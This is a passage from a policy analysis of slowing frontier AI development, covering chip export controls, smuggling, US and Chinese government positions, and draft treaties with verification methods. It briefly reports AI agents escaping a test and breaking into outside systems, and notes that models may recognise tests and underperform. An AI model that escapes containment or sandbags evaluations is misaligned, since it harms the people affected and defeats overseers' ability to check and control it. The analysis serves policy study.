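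**Chips.** American policy currently restricts sales of the best chips to China but allows sales of some weaker ones. In January 2026 the Trump administration released rules on these sales as a step towards managing their volume. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argues that the controls do not protect America's relative advantage in compute. Nvidia's H200 is well behind the company's best chips, but it has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, the best Chinese chip in the comparison. Large sales of chips like the H200 could narrow the gap that Parrack relies on.

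China has the money and electricity for AI chips. City Journal reports that the state-owned Bank of China pledged 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, to finance AI computing centres, and that the country added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in a single year. It also warns that two of Nvidia's B30A chips used together would nearly match one B300, Nvidia's best. Limiting the power of each chip therefore does little without also limiting how many China can buy.

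Smuggling weakens the controls further. tilmanr and Schaeffer list smuggled compute among the American sources of Chinese capability, and Anthropic thinks evasion of the controls has helped Chinese laboratories stay close. The amount smuggled is hard to establish because smugglers have reason to hide it. An American government deciding whether to slow down could therefore overestimate its advantage by missing chips that China already has.

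Kokotajlo would either enforce the chip export controls properly or repeal them. Poor enforcement could leave the United States without a secure lead. He told 80,000 Hours that smuggling could also ruin a later agreement, because the Chinese government might not know where all its own chips were and so could not prove it was complying.

Gan's formula treats diffusion as a steady flow, but a thief who copied the leader's newest model weights would close most of the gap at once. The leader would lose the months it had to slow down, though its larger stock of chips would still let it run more copies and do research faster.

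American companies are not ready for that kind of theft. Citing a 2024 RAND study, Parrack writes that frontier labs are not on track to secure themselves against a hostile state and would probably need help. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has already deeply penetrated all of them, though he says there is little public information. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres also depend on Chinese components, which could be used for surveillance or sabotage, and that moving those supply chains to the US would take years.

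A slowdown could give companies time to improve security, which is one purpose of Anthropic's delay in pretraining. Parrack argues that a lead is of little use if other states can steal it overnight. But companies would have to start improving security promptly, because a slowdown also gives thieves more time to steal the same model.

Of the ways AI capabilities spread between countries, distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) looks like the easiest to restrict. tilmanr and Schaeffer single it out because it plausibly contributes a lot to Chinese models and is easier to fix than most other channels. Companies can check who their customers are, share information about suspicious accounts and limit unusual patterns of use. So far this relies largely on their own efforts, and the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba show how much can get through. Even perfect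 policing of accounts would not stop diffusion, because published research and open weights would remain available.

There is also a limit to what these measures could achieve together. Under Gan's equations, China would take about 20 months to catch up with a halted United States if all diffusion stopped, and about 29 months if the United States also halved the speed of China's own research. Current policies are likely to have much smaller effects on both diffusion and China's research speed.

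### Plan B

Even 29 months would be far less than the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks are needed. Slowing down for many years would probably require an agreement with China.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out what the United States could do without an international agreement. Under Plan D, companies race as fast as they can. Under Plan C, the government "burns the lead", using its few months' advantage to add safeguards but never slowing down enough for China to win. Under Plan B, the government does the same but also tries to hold China back, possibly by sabotaging Chinese AI projects. Plan B is a fallback for when negotiations fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race. The United States would then develop AI as slowly as it could without losing.

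Plan B could give the United States more time than Plan C, but probably not the many years that Lifland wants. By Gan's equations, the United States would have to stop all diffusion and slow China's own research by 93 percent to gain five years. That would mean disabling most of the Chinese AI industry and keeping it disabled while China tried to rebuild.

China has nuclear weapons and might treat a sabotage campaign as an attack. Kokotajlo himself counts a world war among the main dangers of the race, because states could panic as a rival approached superintelligence. Sabotage would give China another reason to panic, and to hide its AI projects where spies and inspectors would struggle to find them. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) favors threatening trade restrictions to bring China to an agreement.

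Kokotajlo says the United States could avoid the failure that leads to Plan B. In the group's scenarios, talks collapse because the United States refuses to let China verify American compliance. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. If China refused, the United States would have lost some of its lead, perhaps only a few months under a moderate limit, but it could speed up again. China would also have weaker American models to copy.

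## What governments want

American officials could invite China to match their rules only if the United States had rules of its own, but so far the federal government has put winning first. The administration describes a "race" that it intends to win on an official website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. It reasons that whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security rewards.

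On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The new term is misleading because a federal document that uses it may concern an ordinary chatbot.

### Trump's position

Trump opposes slowing AI development mainly because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). In mid-September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters. But Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders his government opposed "any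 form of robust regulation", though he accepted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

His tone has softened more than his policy. A moderate cap on research compute might pass the test he set in early November, since the United States could probably keep its lead under such a cap, but it would be hard to reconcile with what he said two weeks later.

The administration wants to see powerful models early. Under an executive order of June 2026, officials can examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before developers share them with other trusted partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the order with a rejected draft that allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final version. The review takes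 place before release to others, so a company could probably still use the model in its own research in the meantime, and that use matters most for pace.

Outsiders know little about how officials carry out these reviews. In September a coalition asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that legislators need the framework to turn it into law.

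The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, creates no legal duties and relies on the companies' own controls, which should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models do not break into technical systems. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

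*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the document "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as finished and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. So those who signed agree on a list of precautions, but the people involved still disagree about whether the government should require anything more.

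Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Trump said it would coordinate federal work so that the United States leads in AI, but did not say what powers it would have (The News International, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*). Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a matter of national security, though this is an inference from one appointment. The appointment could lead to closer attention to dangerous models, more secrecy about them, or both.

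### Voters and Congress

Most Americans are more worried about the speed of AI development than their president is. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults polled in late September said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, while 8 percent said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent said too quickly, as did 54 percent of Republicans. The poll, by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 people and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

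About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China, which is Trump's main argument against a slowdown. Two thirds disapproved of how he was handling AI.

These answers don't show that voters would accept a slowdown that required sacrifices from them. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may be thinking of job losses, data centres or electricity bills, and might not support a cap on research compute. Neither party has much to gain from the issue yet. Only 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 percent the Republicans, while 39 percent trusted neither.

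Congress could act without Trump's support, but it would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. Its members have proposed very different bills. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying their most advanced models unless they took part in a federal programme that tests for loss of control and other dangers. The SANDBOX Act, which the Republican Ted Cruz introduced the same month, would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules that hinder them. Amodei's five principles are much closer to Hawley and Blumenthal's bill than to Cruz's.

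Neither bill limits the pace of AI development, though mandatory testing could cause delays. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Legislators are also divided over whether federal law should replace state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that his administration considers too burdensome. California's SB 27 would be an obvious target if it passed. For supporters of pacing, a weak federal law that overrode state laws could be worse than none, because the only detailed bill with a cap and a waiting period is a state bill.

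### How much money depends on AI

A government that slowed AI down would also take a financial risk. Basu writes that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly seeking private funding at about $1.4 trillion. Together, these valuations equal roughly a tenth of annual US output. The $650 billion that four technology companies planned to spend in 2026 equals about 2 percent of that output.

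Listed companies matter even more to ordinary savers. At the end of 2025, seven large technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of American shares. The richest tenth of American households own nearly 90 percent of the shares held by households, but many other people depend on the same companies through their pensions.

A cap on research compute need not reduce revenue at first, but it would delay future models, and share prices depend on the profits investors expect from them. Politicians who fear a crash therefore have a reason to resist even a mild slowdown. An accident could be just as bad for investors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

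### What China has said

Chinese leaders talk about the dangers of AI more readily than Trump does. Around the September summit in Washington, President Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatens humanity, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). After the summit, China called its talks with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

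Earlier official statements are more specific. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024, lists the risk of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to seize control from humans. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that AI brought unprecedented risks, and he called for early-warning and emergency-response systems.

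At the same meeting he urged China to become self-reliant in advanced chips and basic software. The government wants AI that it can control, and it wants rapid, widespread adoption. The cabinet's "AI Plus" plan, issued four months later, set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

China also objects to outside limits on its development. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for human control, but opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI and coercive measures that disrupt supply chains. These objections are aimed at American export controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which China would like to host in Shanghai.

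None of these statements commits China to slowing down, so any claim about its willingness to do so is an inference. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that concern about catastrophic risks had spread from scientists to parts of the political elite. He said it was unclear how far this would change policy.

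Some leading Chinese scientists would go further than their government. In March 2024 the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Chinese and Western colleagues in Beijing in calling for several "red lines". One was that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That is close to the limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei now wants. But the scientists spoke for themselves, and the government has not adopted their red lines as law.

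The AI Plus plan may mean that the Chinese government mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals. If so, it might lose fairly little by giving up the race to superintelligence, because models much like today's would serve most of its purposes. But the plan may instead be a way to build the chips, data and industry China needs to compete at the frontier later. The large state-backed investment in computing centres is consistent with either aim, and so is China's open release of strong models, which wins customers now and keeps American companies under pressure.

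China would plausibly consider a mutual limit if it did not lock in American dominance. If both countries capped research at the same percentage of their compute, the United States would still have about nine times as much research compute. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for looser chip controls in return, and American negotiators would be reluctant to give up the advantage that makes pacing look safe to them.

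### What the two governments have agreed

Xi's state visit produced the first US-China agreements on AI since Trump returned to office that could directly affect the risk of accidents. Both governments had earlier endorsed some general principles. AI is seventh of the eight items in China's official list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

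| Date | What both governments accepted | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The Bletchley Declaration, with 26 other countries and the EU | Cooperation on frontier risks, including possible catastrophic harm; no limits |
| November 2024 | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | A shared principle, with no checks |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Talks, with the next exchange due in November |
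| September 2026 | A communication channel for AI incidents | Setting one up |
| September 2026 | A memorandum on military crisis communication | Concluding one as soon as possible |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements on the September results. The wording is almost the same, except that the American statement uses "Super Intelligence". Neither statement defines an incident, gives a deadline for reporting one, or mentions a slowdown. The harder economic issues also remain open. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that the two sides extended their trade truce by only two months and left technology restrictions to later talks.

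The incident channel could still be useful. Suppose an American company's agents escaped a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect a state attack. A prompt message from American officials could help prevent retaliation, but only if they knew what had happened. OpenAI was slow to connect its models to the Hugging Face attack. The channel's usefulness therefore depends on how well companies monitor their agents and how quickly they have to report what they find.

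A government that says an attack was an accident also needs the other side to believe it, and a government that had ordered the attack could say the same thing. Investigators would need logs and other evidence that they could show to a foreign government, and companies are reluctant to share even some of this evidence with METR.

Governments agree to talks more easily than to limits, and the Trump administration has been hostile to international control of AI. At the United Nations in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". A direct bargain with China would avoid that objection, at least in form. The September agreements suggest that this is the more promising approach, though they are only a very small step toward such a bargain.

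### Europe, Britain and the countries that make the chips

The European Union has gone further than the United States or Britain in regulating frontier models, but it has few frontier companies. Its leaders worry about safety and about dependence on American and Chinese technology. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for large computing centres it calls gigafactories. Four American companies planned to spend about three times that total in 2026.

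The EU has also postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or later. The delay helps European businesses that use AI. It does not suspend the separate duties of frontier developers. It suggests that Europe feels strong pressure to catch up, but it is weak evidence that Europe has given up on controlling the most dangerous models.

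Britain hosted the 2023 summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration and set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and is one of the few public bodies with real expertise in them. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 the Labour government had not introduced a bill to create them. In January 2025 the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aimed to increase public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. At a summit in Paris the next month, Britain and the United States refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that China and the EU signed.

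A slowdown is attractive to a country without a leading AI company because it gives the country's own developers time to catch up. But if the leading countries agreed to freeze the frontier, other countries might suspect that the freeze was meant to keep them behind.

Some of these countries have more influence over chips than over models. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung produce most of the fast memory that goes into them. Japan supplies specialised equipment and materials. Together, their governments could make a limit on new compute much easier to enforce, or refuse to help with one they thought unfair.

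Their influence works slowly, because chips already in data centres keep running. If a country's compute would otherwise double every six months, cutting off all new chips would leave it with half as much as it would have had after six months, and a quarter as much after a year. A cutoff would therefore work fast enough to support a long slowdown but too slowly to stop a sudden breakthrough.

These countries are not entirely free to use their position either. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, largely under American pressure, and the machines contain American parts. Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence. Neither country seems likely to withhold chips or machines from American companies to force a slowdown. They could more realistically ask to join negotiations between the two largest powers.

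China has some leverage of its own over the supply chain because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that makers of chips and other electronics need. During the September summit, American officials complained that Chinese deliveries were falling short.

### Why fear produces speed and secrecy

Most of these governments do not want an uncontrolled race, but each has reasons to behave as if one were under way. American officials believe any delay would be dangerous because strong Chinese models appear only a few months behind their own. American export controls and White House promises to win the race have convinced Chinese officials that they need their own chips and models as soon as possible. European governments worry about depending on one of the two countries. Each government's response reinforces the others' belief that they are right to hurry.

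The same fear encourages secrecy. A government that reveals how capable its best models are tells its rivals what to copy or steal, and one that reveals a weakness may invite pressure. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's findings for similar reasons, which probably also explain the limits on foreign access to Chinese models that Beijing has reportedly considered. But when governments cannot see each other's progress, they have to guess, and national security officials will tend to assume the worst. A country could then speed up in response to a rival's project that was much weaker than it feared, or did not exist.

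Governments could weaken this cycle without giving away a technological lead by exchanging safety test results, accident reports and plans for responding to accidents. They could do this through the new dialogue long before they trusted each other enough to discuss limits on research.

Neither government would gain from an AI that its developers could not control, whichever country built it. This shared interest has limits, because each government may think its own developers are careful enough and the other's are not. The two could also still race if officials believe that the only safe superintelligence is one they build first.

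Accidents give both governments a more immediate reason to cooperate, since an AI agent that escapes a test can break into computers in another country within seconds. The White House accord calls for American companies to prevent such break-ins, and the incident channel is meant for those that happen anyway. Both governments can support this work even if they think extinction is very unlikely.

The United States and China also share an interest in keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists. The attacker who broke into South Korean banks with a Chinese open model needed no help from the Chinese government and could have chosen Chinese banks instead. Acting on that interest would be harder for China, because its companies have won many customers by publishing their models' weights, while the strongest American models are mostly closed. A joint standard for withholding models with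 dangerous cyber or biological abilities would therefore restrict Chinese developers more at first, and American negotiators would probably have to offer China something in return.

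## What an international agreement would contain and how it would be checked

The talks that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 place no limit on AI development, but researchers have worked out what a treaty with limits could contain. The two most detailed designs depend on knowing where the world's AI chips are and what they are being used for. They differ on when AI development should stop and how it should restart.

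### Plan S, an early halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project calls a long halt of this kind Plan S.

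The draft limits training by the number of operations a run uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

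The ban starts at 10²⁴ training operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which California's SB 53 applies. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that limit by mid-2025, including the open-weight DeepSeek-V3. People could keep using these models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. They would rather measure capability directly, but think counting operations is the best substitute available.

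The rules on chips measure computing power in multiples of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Within 120 days, each country would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running efficiently, they would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a monitored building and use them remotely. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

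Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Treaty members could normally buy chips from one another but would generally refuse to sell them to other countries, which gives those countries a reason to join.

The United States and China would start as the only members of an executive council, and each could veto any decision. A technical body under the council would run the inspections and adjust the thresholds. Members would first respond to violators with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go on to disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist, so they propose starting with information exchanges and confidence-building measures before any limits.

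They also acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, hurt financial markets, end the American lead and expose some secrets to inspectors.

The draft is meant to halt AI development before AI can do much AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that a later halt would need controls on running models as well as on training them. By Anthropic's own measure, AI now leads about a quarter of the company's research and development, so a treaty signed in 2027 would probably need the more intrusive controls they hoped to avoid.

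### Plan A, a later pause

The AI Futures Project sets out the course it prefers, Plan A, as a year-by-year story in *AI 2040*. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the plan at length in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the story, the two governments reach an agreement in 2029, after several alarming AI models lead them to believe they are losing control of events. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side can audit.

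AI development then continues under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba still train and sell models. Researchers must publish their ideas, so neither country can gain a secret lead in methods.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, both countries pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment. Nobody has to trust them fully, because they run in guarded data centres, other AIs monitor everything they do, and the network connections are so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. The pause ends in 2040, when researchers are very confident that the AIs are aligned. Governments then give the AIs the final say over decisions such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Without the agreement,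 superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this scenario.

If researchers have not solved alignment by 2040, the pause can continue indefinitely, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of its interview with Kokotajlo. But he predicts that in the real world "we are not going to solve these problems in time."

Many governments would probably find the last step harder to accept than any limit on chips. A president who agreed to foreign inspectors in data centres might still refuse to give an AI a veto over the country's nuclear weapons. But the earlier steps do not depend on the last one, so a government could agree to the pause without promising the handover.

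### Stopping early or stopping late

| | Plan S | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When the frontier stops | When the treaty takes effect | 2035, at the level of top human experts |
| What the limit measures | Operations used in training | Capability |
| Research on better AI | Illegal if it advances the frontier | Public, with efforts to slow better algorithms |
| What has to happen before a restart | A record of solving alignment problems over several years, expert consensus, controls on misuse and a globally monitored project | Great confidence that the AIs are aligned |
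| Likely length | As long as necessary, potentially decades | About five years, or longer if needed |

The main disagreement is over whether AI can do the alignment research. If it can, stopping now would leave humanity without its best researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that relying on the first AIs with human-level ability would be "an irresponsible gamble", because those AIs may not be able to solve the problem quickly and might be neither aligned nor controllable. They add that stronger AIs would be more dangerous to build.

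The AI Futures Project argues against waiting longer because agreements decay, so this one has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The project also expects that cheats would get closer to dangerous AI each year, better technology would let smaller groups build it, and other threats, such as engineered pandemics, would continue in the meantime.

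Each plan depends on something nobody has done before. Plan A requires evaluators to recognise expert-level AI before developers go past it, although capability tests are already becoming less reliable. Developers would also stop too late under this plan if the danger lies just above today's models. Plan S requires governments to hold back a valuable technology for longer than most politicians' careers, and researchers could spend those decades learning little if alignment research needs stronger models than today's.

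The groups disagree less than their plans suggest. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". One participant suggested a compromise that would sharply restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly, and guessed that it could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. All of these plans begin by finding and monitoring chips, so governments could start that work before choosing among them.

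Other countries would also have to cooperate. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Plan A would place Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could easily destroy them if the agreement collapsed. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that this treats sovereign countries as convenient locations, when Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and others would bargain hard for technology and security guarantees.

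Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows international inspections of its nuclear facilities under a separate arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.

### Finding the chips

Countries cannot rely on each other's reports, and UN advisers say the same of companies' reports in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors therefore have to start by finding the hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ten methods, some of which need no permission from the other side. A country can study satellite and thermal images, electricity use and customs records, and reward insiders who report violations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* supports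 using satellite images as one of several checks.

These methods work best on large sites. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their proposed limit is only 16, so enforcing it would depend on domestic police, sales records and informants. These work well when a government wants to find the chips, but much less well if it is hiding them.

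*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips more than buildings. Training can now be spread across several sites, which makes each one less conspicuous, while chip production remains concentrated in a few factories. Given access, inspectors could use existing technology to count the chips a factory makes, follow them to their buyers, and check through visits and cameras that they stay there.

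Chips could also report their own locations. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it was. Inspectors would then need to make fewer visits, but today's chips are not secure enough to stop a government from faking their locations.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remainder is still a lot of compute. If China had the 4.6 million AI chips that the Center for Strategic and International Studies forecast for the end of 2025, the missing 1.5 percent would be 69,000 chips. If they were as powerful as H100s and worked together efficiently, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about four hours. Many Chinese chips are weaker than that, but even at a tenth of the speed they would take less than two days.

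A search that good could therefore support Plan A but still be too weak to enforce Plan S's training limit on a government determined to cheat. Plan A can tolerate some hidden chips because the declared AIs keep improving until 2035 and should stay well ahead of a small secret project. Under Plan S the declared AIs stop improving, so a secret project only has to surpass a fixed level of capability.

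### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. One method is to account for all the time the chips could have been running. The operator declares every job, and the inspectors check the declarations and calculate whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

A lower limit on the size of training runs is safer if people obey it, but checking it requires far more precise inspection. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10²⁴ operations take an H100 chip about 281,000 hours. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips has 7.3 million chip-hours a month, so a run that broke a 10²⁴ limit could use as little as 3.8 percent of them. Larsen and Dean hope to measure a company's use of compute to within about 6 percent, which would not be accurate enough to detect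 such a run. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would be much easier to check this way, because a banned run would occupy the whole site for almost four months.

Inspectors can check declarations more precisely by rerunning a random sample of the declared work and comparing the results. If they rerun 1 percent of all jobs, and a country has hidden a forbidden training run behind 300 false declarations, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 percent. This takes little computing power, but inspectors need a computer that both countries trust, and no such computer exists. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a workaround in which several machines repeat the same calculation and check one another, so that neither country has to trust any single digital chip.

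Another approach is to make forbidden training impractical. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Inspectors could allow fast connections within small groups of chips but only slow connections between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access but only minor changes to existing technology. It would stop working if somebody invented a training method that needed much less communication, which is one reason Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research.

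Monitoring devices could provide finer detail. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers devices that record traffic inside a data centre and let an automated system check it without showing the contents to the other country. These devices could show, for instance, that the chips run only approved models. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In November 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. In 2026 Alexander still estimated that the monitoring technology for Plan A was one to two years away.

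Governments may already be able to check an agreement. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's frontier companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of compute use. Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. Inspectors could question staff, check the largest computing jobs first and use AI to search the records. They could enforce detailed rules that would be hard to check from outside, such as a ban on AI that does research without human direction.

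The proposal makes a strong case that technology is not the only way to verify a slowdown, but it would require companies to disclose a great deal. OpenAI, for example, would have to show its internal Slack messages to Chinese officials. It has not given even its own embedded assessors access to those messages. AI Frontiers argues that determined states can steal most of these secrets anyway. Even if that is right, a government that believed it could keep its secrets would have little reason to agree. Inspectors inside known companies also cannot see undeclared laboratories.

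### Checking that reported tests are genuine

An agreement that limits AI capability needs trustworthy test results. If two countries promise to stay below a certain level, each has to know that the other tested its real model and not a weaker one. Each also wants to keep its model's weights and test questions secret from the other.

Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. The chip could confirm that the weights being tested are the ones the company uses for customers or research. Nvidia already sells chips with a basic version of this protection, but it may not withstand an attack by a well-funded government. Until the protection can withstand such an attack, inspectors would have to supervise tests in person.

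Even a perfectly secure test can mislead if the model recognises the test and underperforms, or if the evaluators ask the wrong questions. This matters much more for Plan A, whose ceiling is a level of capability, than for Plan S, whose main limit inspectors can check without understanding the model at all.

| Task | Possible now, given access | Still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Factory records, site visits, satellite images, informants | Chips that securely report their location |
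| Ruling out forbidden training | Inspectors inside companies; slower connections between groups of chips | Tamper-proof monitors; shared computers for rerunning work |
| Confirming test results | Tests under supervision | Chips that can resist attacks by states; tests that models cannot recognise |
| Restricting research | Informants, interviews, intelligence | Reliable automated review of code and of AI agents' work |

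The verification methods available today are more intrusive than those designed to protect secrets, most of which still need development. Governments that want a less intrusive agreement later therefore have reason to fund that development now, whether or not they intend to sign anything soon.

### Why hidden chips become more powerful

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. During a halt, a secret project with a small number of chips could therefore catch up with a frontier that stands still. The time it needs is roughly

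t = h · log₂(1/s)

Here s is the project's compute as a share of what the leader had when it stopped, and h is the time in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by half. With the eight months that Carlsmith cites, and the range of 5 to 14, the formula gives these results:

| Hidden compute, as a share of the leader's | If needs halve every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
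|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1.5 percent | 2.5 years | 4.0 years | 7.1 years |
| 1 percent | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It calculates that a project with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage, which is harder than catching up. For a project of that size to need ten years just to catch up, h would have to be about 20 months. This is possible, because a halt would leave far fewer people and chips to improve algorithms, but it would be much less likely if the secret project had AI that could do the research itself.

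Any fixed limit on hardware also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues use a similar estimate, that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. To keep the same protection, their limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to look for single chips, and eventually for ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and wrong.

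Carlsmith concludes that a compute-based agreement could probably hold for a few years, and perhaps decently longer, but that algorithmic progress might make a halt of several decades impossible. Plan A's five-year pause fits this estimate better than Plan S does, unless Plan S can also slow research.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would outlaw research that advances frontier AI or undermines inspections. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to sustain a long halt.

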